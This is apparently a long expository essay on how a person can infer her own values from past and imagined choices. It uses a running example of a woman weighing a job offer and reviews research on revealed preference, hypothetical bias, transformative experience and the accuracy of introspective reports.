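A model like this could still help separate Mara's devotion from her fear. Refusing a job brings immediate relief, as eating a donut brings immediate pleasure, while the benefits of going come later. If she wanted to go but expected her nerve to fail, she might have asked a friend to post her acceptance before she could withdraw it. That request would make little sense if she preferred to stay near her parents.

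### Can economists ignore the difference?

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that the objections about belief show only that economists must describe options as the chooser sees them. Economists can still treat preferences as patterns in what that person chooses or would choose. If Mara thought the four jobs were insecure, her refusals reveal a preference for the hospital over well-paid but insecure jobs far from home. Economists don't have to decide whether love or fear explains that preference.

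Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, writes that models of choice apply more widely when they don't specify what causes the choices. One such model can cover choices made from habit, impulse, obligation and calculation. Researchers have even applied such models to rats and pigeons.

She also doubts that the preferences in these models describe anything in people's minds. To be consistent, the preferences have to rank very specific options, such as having coffee on a morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. But when people explain why they had coffee, they usually just say they wanted some.

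Hausman replies that an economist can't find out what people believe about their options without making assumptions about their preferences. He also objects to defining preferences by what someone *would* choose. Nobody has observed such a choice, so the economist must be assuming that the person has a present disposition to choose the option if she believed she could have it. To Hausman, this disposition is already a preference in the mental sense. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, similarly hold that preferences are real but unobservable, like electrons. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the recent defences of revealed preference, including Thoma's, fail.

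In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends describing options in whatever way best captures the pattern in someone's choices, and only then asking which mental states explain it. She thinks that assuming from the start that the preferences in the model are mental states would prejudge that question.

An employer needs only the pattern in Mara's choices to forecast whether she will accept a similar offer. Mara also needs to explain the pattern, because whether she should accept depends on the explanation. She can still follow Thoma's order of work without taking a side in the dispute.

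### Explaining one's own choices

Mara seems better placed than an economist to infer her values, because she made the choices herself. This helps only if she remembers something about them that the choices alone don't show.

She needs to know what she believed when she refused, not what she has learned since. If one of the four employers went bankrupt last year, she may now think she always saw it coming. An email she sent a friend at the time, saying the company looked shaky, would be better evidence than her memory.

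She also needs to know which features of the jobs affected her choice. She would have to know what she would have done if her father had been well. Remembering that she thought about him isn't enough, because she might have refused anyway.

Finally, she needs a way to tell which choices were mistakes. Regret may help, depending on why she feels it. If she is sorry only because she has since learned that the jobs were secure, she is correcting a belief. If she knew at the time that they were secure and felt that evening that she had let herself down, fear is the more likely reason she refused, and her refusal may have been weakness of will. If the regret began when a friend got rich in one of those cities, her values may have changed, or she may just be envious. She can also miss the money without thinking she chose wrongly.

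Armstrong and Mindermann reject simply relying on people's own assessments of their rationality, because those assessments vary with culture and with details as trivial as question order, and because people are partly blind to their own biases. To an outside observer, Mara's statement that she was afraid is also just more behaviour. The observer can explain both it and her refusals with any reward function, unless he assumes that she is trying to tell the truth and knows what it is.

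Mara can at least dismiss the most extreme explanations, such as that she has no goals. It is hard to see how she could believe that while working out which job would serve her goals best. But she could sincerely believe any of the three accounts in the first table and be wrong. Whether people report accurately on themselves is a separate question.

An example from Armstrong and Mindermann suggests what better access would look like. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confident play that he has a stronger hand. Her call fits both explanations, although the goals are opposite. If Alice were a computer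 program, someone could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low.

Introspection would have to give Mara something like that code. But the code helps only if its labels mean what they seem to mean, and Mara's labels for her own feelings may not, since what she calls love for her parents may partly be fear of leaving.

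She can also look for questions that she would answer differently depending on which of the three accounts is true. She might ask whether she would have taken the jobs with a ten-year guarantee, and whether she would have gone if a friend had accepted for her and she couldn't back out. If she was devoted to her parents, she should say no to both. If she only doubted that the jobs would last, the guarantee should have been enough. If she was afraid, the guarantee would have made little difference, but she might have been grateful to the friend.

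## Imagined choices as evidence

No employer will offer Mara a ten-year guarantee or let a friend accept a job for her, so she can only imagine what she would choose in those cases. Imagining also lets her change one thing at a time, which she could never do with her real offers. She can keep the salary and the work fixed and imagine the city one hour away instead of six. If her choice changes, distance is probably the reason, unless she has changed something else without noticing.

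The drawback is that she might choose differently if the offer were real.

### Three questions about the same offer

When Mara asks herself, "Would I take the job if the city were three hours away?", she could be choosing within the imagined situation, by supposing that she has the offer and deciding whether to take it. She could also be predicting what she would do, or asking what a person in her position ought to do.

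Her answers to these questions may all differ. She may decide in her imagination to go, predict that she would lose her nerve on the day, and think that a daughter ought to stay near her parents.

| Question | How she answers it | What would show that she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What do I choose in this case? | She weighs the options as if she had to decide now | Finding that she had pictured the options wrongly |
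| What would I do? | She looks at her habits, her nerves and her past choices | Getting the offer and doing the opposite |
| What ought one to do? | She looks for reasons that would apply to anyone in her position | A good argument on the other side |

An imagined choice is simple to test as a prediction of what someone will do, but not as evidence of their values. If Mara imagines choosing to go and then refuses a real offer, she may have misjudged what she wanted, or she may have judged it correctly and lost her nerve. Experiments that compare imagined with real choices usually treat the real ones as the standard. This is right for testing predictions, but a real choice can be a lapse, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show which choice is better evidence of someone's values.

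### Paying to spare someone pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a computer multiplied their remaining money by a random number between one and ten, so they could earn up to £200. They had met the volunteer, actually an accomplice of the researchers, and had felt a mild sample shock themselves. They then watched the volunteer's hand react in a video that they believed was live but that the researchers had filmed earlier.

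Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, but people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep anything, while everyone with real money kept some. The researchers had also described the task to 88 other people, and 74% wrongly predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

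The two versions differed in other ways, though. The readers answered a single question about whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it at the other person's expense. The people with real money made 20 separate decisions on a sliding scale. They paid about 37p each time on average, and someone who does that may feel that she has been fairly considerate. The two groups were also different people, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual was wrong about herself.

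In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the imagined version more realistic in three steps. One group of 63 people read a longer description. Another 18 worked through all 20 decisions on a computer. A last group of 15 also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more at each step, and the last group kept about as much as the people with real money. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of £3, but a gap of £11 had almost disappeared.

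### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets led students into a laboratory with two cages wired to a shock machine. The students were told that in 20 seconds the machine would give five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. No shock was actually delivered. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of 83 others who read about the same situation said they would not press it.

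On average, the students in the laboratory thought it 55% likely that there would be no shocks, so pressing the button may have troubled many of them less than if they had been certain the shocks would happen. But they reported a lot of discomfort, and the results were much the same when the researchers took each student's scepticism into account.

Every student had already read ten imaginary dilemmas and rated, on a five-point scale, how morally appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save several. Each extra point roughly doubled the odds that a student would press the imaginary button. It multiplied the odds of pressing the real one by 1.35, an increase that could easily have been due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that imaginary dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

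This conclusion went beyond the evidence. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt (2019) pointed out that a clear link in one group and an unclear link in another don't show that the two links differ, and they found no significant difference when they tested for one. Bostyn and Arne Roets (2019) accepted this in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, but added that their study was too small for such a test. The ratings were also about what one ought to do, whereas the button required a choice, so a student could consistently think that pressing it was wrong and still press it.

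Later experiments found that imagined choices partly predict real ones. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and other colleagues put 794 people in a room with three volunteers. Two of the volunteers would receive a real, painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Participants' earlier answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately predict" what they did, according to the abstract. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

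Participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that people's first decisions did not help predict their second. If one real choice can't predict another a few minutes later, it is unsurprising that a choice imagined two weeks earlier is a poor guide. But the second choice was slightly different, because somebody had already suffered. The switches seem to show that many participants cared about a kind of fairness that the original dilemma gave them no chance to express.

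Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found a link between imagined and real choices over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four or five years earlier and gave them similar problems in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses instead of killing people. Those who had always minimised deaths in the imaginary problems were 13 percentage points more likely always to minimise lost bonuses. The link was weaker for pulling the lever when that did no good or made things worse. The study shows that people's attitudes towards harm persist to some extent. It doesn't show that they withstand temptation, because the stakes were tiny and the person choosing was sure to keep her own dollar.

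### Imaginary money

Economists have compared imagined and real choices many times, because governments want to know what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as a cleaner lake. They call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found that the median ratio of imagined to real payments was 1.35, lower than the ratio of two or three that people usually believe.

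Both figures could be right, because a few of the ratios were very large. For example, the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8 have a median of 1.35 but an average of 2.65. A larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and put the overstatement at a factor of two.

Mara can use these figures to check how much a similar bias would matter. Suppose her imagined trade-offs between salary and distance give family a weight of 0.8, where money has a weight of 1. Given her scores for the hospital and the firm, she should then stay if her weight on helping is above 0.1, which it almost certainly is. If she has overstated what she would give up by a factor of 1.35, her real weight on family is about 0.59, and she should stay only if her weight on helping is above 0.72. If she has overstated it by a factor of two, the threshold rises to 1.3. The studies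 were not about parents, so she shouldn't use either factor to correct her own answers, but a bias of ordinary size could reverse her decision.

### Where imagined and real choices agree

Imagined choices sometimes match real ones very closely. Pablo Brañas-Garza and his colleagues asked about 2,000 people in Spain, Nigeria and the UK to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. Some received the money they chose, some had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and some knew that the money was imaginary. All three groups showed about the same patience.

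In a 2015 paper, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared imagined choices with real votes. Some Swiss towns used to hold secret ballots on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. The researchers surveyed Swiss people using similar descriptions of imaginary applicants, and estimated how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, raised or lowered an applicant's chances. In the most accurate version of the survey, which showed two applicants side by side, these estimates were on average within about two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

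The imagined choices in both studies were easy to picture. People know what money is like, and the real Swiss voters had also decided by reading a short description. Both studies compared groups, so neither shows that each person would choose the same way in imagination as in reality. But the Swiss result is encouraging for Mara because it concerns how much different attributes count, which is what she wants to know about her own choices.

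### Why the answers differ

The simplest explanation of the gaps is that people give up nothing when they imagine a sacrifice. This is plausible for hypothetical bias, since people who say they would pay €50 for a cleaner lake don't have to pay it. It fits the shock experiment less well, because the participants who went through the whole procedure with imaginary money had no stakes either, yet they behaved like those who did. However, having no money to gain should have made them more generous and having nobody to hurt should have made them less so, and these effects may have cancelled out.

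FeldmanHall and colleagues also suggest that imagined choices lack emotion. They cite the economist George Loewenstein's work on the "hot–cold empathy gap", which is the difficulty calm people have in foreseeing what they will want when they are afraid, tempted or in pain. Reading about £200 is less tempting than having a chance to win it. But Mara can't tell from this explanation which way to correct her answers. When the choice was real, people in the shock experiment were more willing to let someone suffer for their own gain, while people in the mouse experiment were more willing to hurt one animal to spare five. If emotional alarm makes people refuse to do harm, as Greene's theory holds, more students should have refused when they could see the mice.

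A third explanation is that people fill in missing details differently. People who read that a volunteer would receive "painful but harmless" shocks had to imagine how painful they would be. Those who felt the sample shock, which was the mildest, rated it 3.25 out of 10 on average. If the readers imagined something much worse, the two groups may have valued money and other people's pain in the same way but chosen between different options. The experiment with human volunteers also brought out details that a written dilemma would omit. One participant thought that the two people sitting together at least had each other, while the third was already unlucky to be alone. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that statistical models explained hypothetical bias much better when they included task familiarity and cues from the setting.

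Unfamiliar cases may change how people think. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* discusses the possibility that people use unusual strategies to think about runaway trolleys, rather than the quick and largely implicit thinking they use for everyday moral questions. On this view, Mara's answer to a strange question may be weak evidence of the values that guide her in everyday life.

Finally, Mara may flatter herself. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may use answers to imaginary dilemmas to signal their virtue, and Mara can do this even when she is the only audience. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman makes a related point, drawing on Fiery Cushman's theory that people rationalise an action by attributing to themselves the beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable. Ullman extends this theory to thought experiments from which people draw conclusions about themselves,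 and notes that they rationalise their own actions differently from other people's. Mara invents the scene, decides what she does in it, and then supplies the motive. If she pictures herself giving up a salary for her father, she may conclude that she is devoted, although her only evidence is a scene she made up.

She can guard against this by imagining a colleague who had refused the same jobs and worked the same two Christmases. If Mara would expect the colleague to take the new job but expects herself to stay, she should be able to say what she knows about herself that explains the difference. This check would catch her judging herself more generously than others, but not judging people in general too generously, as the 74% in FeldmanHall's survey seem to have done.

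More detail should help too, if she chooses it fairly. She will probably stay if she imagines her father waving from the station platform, and go if she imagines her first payslip. Imagining an ordinary week in each job, including the evenings, would be a better test than either.

### One-step hypotheticals

Even a well-imagined choice may leave it unclear whether Mara has discovered a preference or made one up. Armstrong, who together with Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, offers an account in *One-step hypothetical preferences* of when such a choice is evidence of a preference that already exists.

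Armstrong observes that people think about very few of their preferences at any one time. While Mara is checking invoices, she isn't thinking about whether she would want her parents to move in with her, but she would have an answer if a friend asked. Armstrong counts this answer as a preference she already holds. He uses "hypothetical" to mean any brief event, such as a question, an email or something on television, that would make a person picture a situation and judge one version of it better than another.

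The judgement is partial because it involves only a few features of the world. Mara may judge that, if her father is ill, living one hour away is better than living six hours away, without specifying her salary, her work or anything else. Formally, her judgement assigns a number to a pair of partial descriptions of the world. The sign shows which one she prefers, and the size shows how strongly, though Armstrong admits that this strength is hard to define.

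Armstrong adds two restrictions to avoid changing the person while asking about her. The event has to be short and the first one in some period, such as a week. Nobody could put thousands of first questions to one person, so he wants an AI to estimate how she would react. He uses the term "one-step hypothetical" for a question about a problem she has never considered. His examples include whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He aims to learn how she would react when she first meets the problem, not what she would think if she were cleverer.

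A reader asked Armstrong whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice and later defend it to stay consistent. He replied "a bit of both". He expects people to contradict themselves more on new problems than on familiar ones, but not to answer at random. He also thinks later rationalisation doesn't matter, because nobody would actually ask all these questions. It does matter for Mara, because she asks herself the questions and remembers her answers.

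Whether the proposal works for her depends on the question. Here are four cases:

- She asks whether she would take the job if her father fell ill. She says no today, and no again a month later when she imagines a phone call from the hospital. This looks like a preference that she already had.

- She asks whether an extra €5,000 a year would make up for living six hours away. As in the experiments with social security numbers, the figure in the question may influence her answer. She would want more money for a longer distance whatever figure she started with, so the sign of her judgement was there already, but the question may have created its size.

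- She asks whether she would abandon her parents for a pay rise, and says no. She then asks whether she would take a job that let her pay for their care, and says yes. The answers conflict, but she didn't make either of them up. She minds leaving her parents and she wants to provide for them, and each wording reminded her of only one of these.

- She asks about the Neanderthals and says that they should have human rights. If she had first pictured them in a nature reserve, she might have said the opposite, and she might have defended either answer an hour later.

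Armstrong's definition seems to count all four of Mara's answers as evidence of preferences, since it requires only that she make a judgement. This is too broad for her answer about the Neanderthals, which shows only how she would react to one question. Before she treats it as evidence of a value, the same concern should appear in her first reactions to other questions, such as how people should treat great apes. Armstrong's restrictions are useful here, because Mara's answers will depend less on one another if she asks herself one question on a subject each week than if she asks twenty in an evening.

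### Experiences that Mara can't imagine

Some choices are hard to make in imagination, however carefully one asks. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire. Her friends who have done it say they love it and would never go back, but that a human can't understand what it is like. She can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because she has no idea how being a vampire would feel. She can't simply trust her friends' enthusiasm either, since becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

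Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if someone can't know what it is like until they have it, as with tasting a new fruit. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone deeply, including what they care about most. Paul's main real-life example, having a first child, is often both.

Suppose Mara, who has no children, asks whether she would take the job if she had a baby. She can work out the cost of childcare and how often her parents could help. But she can't know how she would feel about the child, and having one might change how much she wants to live near her parents. Her answer applies her current values to a life she may be picturing wrongly, so it is much stronger evidence of what she values now than of what she would choose as a mother.

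One response to Paul is that people can learn from those who have had the experience. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman defends relying on their testimony. Richard Pettigrew treats the problem as ordinary uncertainty: a person doesn't know her future utilities but can assign probabilities to them. For example, Mara might judge from her friends' lives that there is a 70% chance that motherhood would give her a weight on family of 1.5, and a 30% chance that it would be 0.5. If her weights on money and helping are 1 and 0.5, staying at the hospital would be better by 5 in the first case and worse by 1 in the second. On average it is better by 3.2, so she should stay.

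The calculation assumes that Mara should decide by the weights she would have later, and whether she should is itself a question about values. Paul herself objects that someone who makes such a choice from statistics alone is no longer deciding from her own point of view. She proposes that people choose partly by whether they want to discover what the new life, and their new preferences, would be like. This would help Mara decide, but her answer would then mainly show how much she wants to find out, and would reveal little about how she weighs money against family.

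Moving six hours away is probably less transformative than having a child. Mara has never done it, but she already knows much of what it would involve, such as long train journeys, weekends on her own and hearing her father's news by phone. She can imagine each of these with some confidence. She is more likely to be wrong about how they would feel together after a year, or whether she would still mind them.

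## How well people can report what they value

Before she examined any of her choices, Mara already believed that she valued family most and money very little. She could treat this belief as evidence too. How much it adds to the evidence from her choices depends on how she formed it.

### Introspection and self-perception

She may know it by introspection. While considering the job abroad, she may have felt uneasy whenever she pictured her parents' kitchen, and nobody else could have noticed that.

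Or she may have worked it out from what she does. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed this account, self-perception theory, in 1965. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, the theory's first postulate is that people learn about their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour and its circumstances. Mara gives 3% of her salary to charity and nobody makes her, so she concludes that she cares about strangers. Her neighbour would conclude the same if he saw her bank statements. If her employer deducted the money without asking, neither of them would learn much about her values from it.

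In a passage that Greenwald (1975) quotes, Bem and his colleague McConnell wrote that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. Mara doesn't need to watch herself limp to know that her foot hurts, but she may have no clear feeling about how much salary an hour of distance is worth.

If Mara's only reason for believing that she cares about helping is that she remembers accepting the clinic work, she would count the same evidence twice by updating on both the belief and the choice. Agreement between her self-report and her estimated weights would also be unimpressive, since both would come from the same choices. But if she has some introspective access to her values, her report can contain information that her choices lack.

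### The case against introspection

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They proposed that when someone explains why she took a job, she relies on a theory about what usually makes people take jobs. Her explanation is correct when the theory happens to suggest the real cause.

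This account differs a little from Bem's, because the person relies on common sense about causes and may not look at her own behaviour. But both accounts imply that an outsider with the same information could explain her choice about as well as she could.

Much of their evidence came from experiments that changed people's behaviour without changing what they said about themselves. In 1967, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides of snakes to people who were afraid of them. The participants heard a sound that they believed was their own heartbeat, and it didn't speed up when a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sound but thought it was noise. Yet when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no sign that they had become braver.

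In another experiment, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, apparently unaware that it had changed. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to the researchers behind such studies, asking how well people's reports matched their behaviour. Only three still had the data and could provide the correlations, all of which were close to zero.

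Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration used four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Passers-by who were asked to pick the best pair chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

These results show that people can miss an influence on their choices, but nobody would think to look for many of these influences. The participants would also have had trouble detecting them. The effect of the false heartbeats, for example, appears only when someone compares two groups, and a participant can't tell by introspection how she would have behaved in the other group. Mara's questions are usually about things she deliberately considered, such as pay and distance, so she may do better than a shopper who has no idea that position matters.

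Nisbett and Wilson also treated agreement between participants' explanations and those of outside observers as evidence against introspection. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that this comparison was confounded. Suppose Mara says she turned down the property company because the work seemed useless, and her neighbour guesses the same. He is relying on common sense, but she may be remembering what she thought at the time. The article also called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argued that participants' guesses about what the experimenters expected could explain some of the new results.

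Johansson et al. (2006) write in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that the experimental debate soon stalled, with the evidence inconclusive on several levels. They had already found another way to test people's explanations.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On a few trials, they used sleight of hand to swap it for the photograph the person had rejected. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013) reports that in 79.6% of these cases, people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made. One man had picked a woman without earrings, but when handed the photograph of the other woman, he said he liked her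 earrings. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

They and Thomas Strandberg later tried the same trick on moral opinions. In their 2012 experiment, people rated how much they agreed with a series of moral statements, and a hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two of them. When the researchers asked people to explain their ratings, 69% missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

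Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer guided the participant in describing how she had chosen. They report that with this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. However, the interview may have mainly helped people remember which face they chose, which would let them notice a swap even if they didn't know why they had chosen that face.

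The same distinction limits what choice blindness shows about introspection. It shows that people can give a sincere, detailed explanation without access to a real reason, since they are explaining a choice they didn't make, but not that they explain their real choices this way. A man who has forgotten which of two similar faces he preferred may look for reasons to prefer the one he was handed, and still know why he married his wife.

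Even so, Mara should be careful when she explains choices from years ago. If her mother says, "You turned down that job abroad because of us," Mara may agree and supply details, whether or not her parents were the reason. Accepting a false account might also change what she prefers afterwards. A later suggestion like this couldn't affect what she wrote in an email at the time.

### Reporting weights after a hundred choices

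In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how much weight they give to things they knowingly compare. They ran five studies with 1,144 American adults. The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs did not test this.

In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options, whose nine attributes were listed in a table. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, which differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The third used real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so they couldn't just click through. Afterwards they reported how much they had cared about each attribute, on a 100-point scale.

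Morris and colleagues then estimated the weights from the choices. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone adds up weighted scores, as in Mara's table of two jobs. The researchers also allowed for three shortcuts that people take, some of which can be combined: using a single attribute, treating every relevant attribute as equally important, and considering only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full weighted sum, so the earlier studies had probably judged many people's reports against the wrong account of how those people chose.

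For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between her nine reported weights and the nine weights that best fitted her choices:

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

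A random guess at the method would be right one time in six. When the researchers left out every attribute with a reported weight near zero, the average correlations were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51, so people also did well on the attributes that mattered to them, not just on the ones they had ignored.

Experts did not expect these results. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists who hadn't heard of it and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their predictions averaged 0.44, and only three of them said 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts predicted almost exactly how many participants would correctly name their own method, so they don't seem to have underrated participants in general.

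Reported weights can correlate highly with the weights that fit a person's choices and still contain an error that matters. Suppose Mara reports weights of 0.5 on money, 0.6 on family and 0.1 on helping, while the weights that fit her choices are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The correlation is 0.87, slightly above the best average in the table. Her average error is 0.1, compared with averages of 0.12 to 0.21 for the participants. But her reported weights favour the hospital by 1.3 points, while the fitted weights favour the firm by 0.3. Her report would be accurate enough for most decisions, but might not be for a close one.

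Accuracy also varied a lot between participants, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers looked for traits that might explain this, including reasoning ability, attention, experience with the type of choice, and how much insight people thought they had into themselves. None of these predicted accuracy after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Some of the variation is probably measurement error, but Mara can't assume her report is accurate just because she feels sure of it.

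### What observers could infer

Even a perfect report could come from self-perception, because someone who has just made 100 choices can see which attributes her chosen homes had in common. To find out whether people knew more than they could infer from their choices, Morris and colleagues recruited another group as observers. Each observer saw all of one earlier participant's choices and reported the weights and method that she seemed to have used. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy, while the original participants had not.

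The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32). They were also less likely to name the correct method.

Observers know a person's behaviour and the situation in which it occurred, which is all that self-perception requires. They also share the common-sense theories of that person's culture about what people want in a home. If participants had only those two sources, the observers should have done as well as they did. The observers did less well, which suggests that participants knew something else. The 1981 objection, that people may still have introspection when observers do equally well, therefore doesn't apply here.

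The extra knowledge may not have come from introspection, though. A participant remembers homes she chose in the past and may have a theory about herself, for instance that she could never stand a small kitchen. Morris and colleagues tested this possibility indirectly. If such private theories explained the gap, people with more experience of choosing homes should have reported more accurately, and observers similar in age and background to the participant should have guessed better. They found neither. These checks are reasonable, but the most useful theory about oneself might not depend on experience or background, and Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out this explanation.

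The design also made accurate reports easier. About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute. Someone who decides at the start to take whichever home is cheaper can report her weights perfectly by remembering that rule, without having to notice how she balances several considerations. The second row of the table shows that the results don't depend on these people. Still, the film study, where they made up only 15% of participants, is probably a better guide to Mara's accuracy, since she is trying to balance at least three things.

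The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it later. Participants gave their reports right after choosing, and a table had named every attribute for them. Mara, by contrast, turned down the property company years ago, nobody told her to pay attention to how she chose, and she had to work out the relevant attributes herself. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has named the attribute for them. They also warn that in choices involving other people, someone may prefer not to know her own biases, or may know them and not want to report them.

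The estimated weights weren't perfect either. The models assumed, for example, that people used the same weights throughout, and such errors would usually make the reports look less accurate than they were. Morris and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds for this task.

Mara could try the same comparison with a friend. She would invent several dozen pairs of jobs, choose between them, and write down her weights before doing any arithmetic. Her friend would see only the choices and write down his guess at her weights. If her weights fit the choices no better than his guesses did, she would have no evidence that introspection helped.

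### Weaker matches from fewer choices

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a similar method, which they call the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, and found much lower correlations. Participants made 14 choices, each between three options with six attributes, and then said what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute. Cash and Oppenheimer compared these stated weights with the revealed weights they estimated from the choices.

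In the first study, 239 people chose between homes on two occasions a day or two apart. The average correlation was 0.54 the first time and 0.53 the second. In the second study, 825 people chose between jobs, homes, romantic partners or colleges, and the averages were all between 0.48 and 0.51. In a third study, on songs, it was 0.39. People nevertheless rated the accuracy of their stated weights at about 80 out of 100.

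Cash and Oppenheimer had earlier found the same for schools. In *How Well Do Parents Know Their Own Preferences*, they asked online workers to imagine being parents choosing a high school. The correlations in two studies were 0.52 and 0.48. They concluded that parents lack the self-knowledge that school choice programmes assume. Many participants may not have been parents, but that doesn't seem to explain the results, which held when the researchers split people by parental status. In later work that Cash and Oppenheimer mention, parents of high-school-aged children knew their weights no better than a general sample did.

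Cash and Oppenheimer's results differ from Morris and colleagues' partly because the correlations measure different things. Morris and colleagues compared the nine attributes within each person, so a high correlation means that the person knew which attributes mattered most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, so a high correlation means, for example, that people who said they cared more than others about the commute also chose as if they did.

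Comparing people is a harder test. Suppose almost everyone in a study gives family about 60% of the weight, money 30% and helping 10%. If they all report exactly those figures, the correlation within each person will be close to 1. But the reports won't show who cares about family slightly more than the others, so the correlation between people will be no better than chance. Reporting typical weights may also partly explain how the observers reached 0.63 for homes.

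Fourteen choices also leave a lot of uncertainty about a person's true weights. Because of this, the statistical model drew each person's estimate towards the group average, which made people look more alike than they were. To see how much this mattered, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always chose by their stated weights and so had perfect self-knowledge. In the four kinds of decision in the second study, these simulated people scored only 0.59 to 0.65. Real people scored about 0.5, which was not far below that, and the difference was statistically significant only for homes.

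The maximum in the school project was much higher, at 0.89, which makes 0.52 look worse. But the simulated people in that project had random weights, so they probably differed from one another more than real people do, and larger differences are easier to detect.

The shortfall is clearer in how often the stated and revealed weights predicted different choices, which was 14–17% of the time for real people and 6–7% for simulated people. So people do make mistakes about their weights, but the correlation of 0.5 exaggerates them.

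In the study with two occasions, the weights revealed by people's choices on the first occasion correctly predicted 83.6% of their choices on the second, and the weights they stated on the first occasion predicted 81.5%. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. The comparison slightly favors the stated weights, because the researchers used people's choices to work out which level of each attribute they liked best. Still, people's own accounts of their weights predicted new choices almost as well as estimates from 14 old ones. This is the most encouraging result for Mara, who has only a few real choices to work with.

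Stated weights were also more stable, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two occasions, compared with 0.47 for revealed weights. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the correlation for revealed weights would have been about 0.75 if people had applied the same preferences both times, so much of the instability came from people choosing differently the second time. This stability doesn't make the stated weights more accurate, since Mara could keep giving the same mistaken description of herself.

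### Language models with known weights

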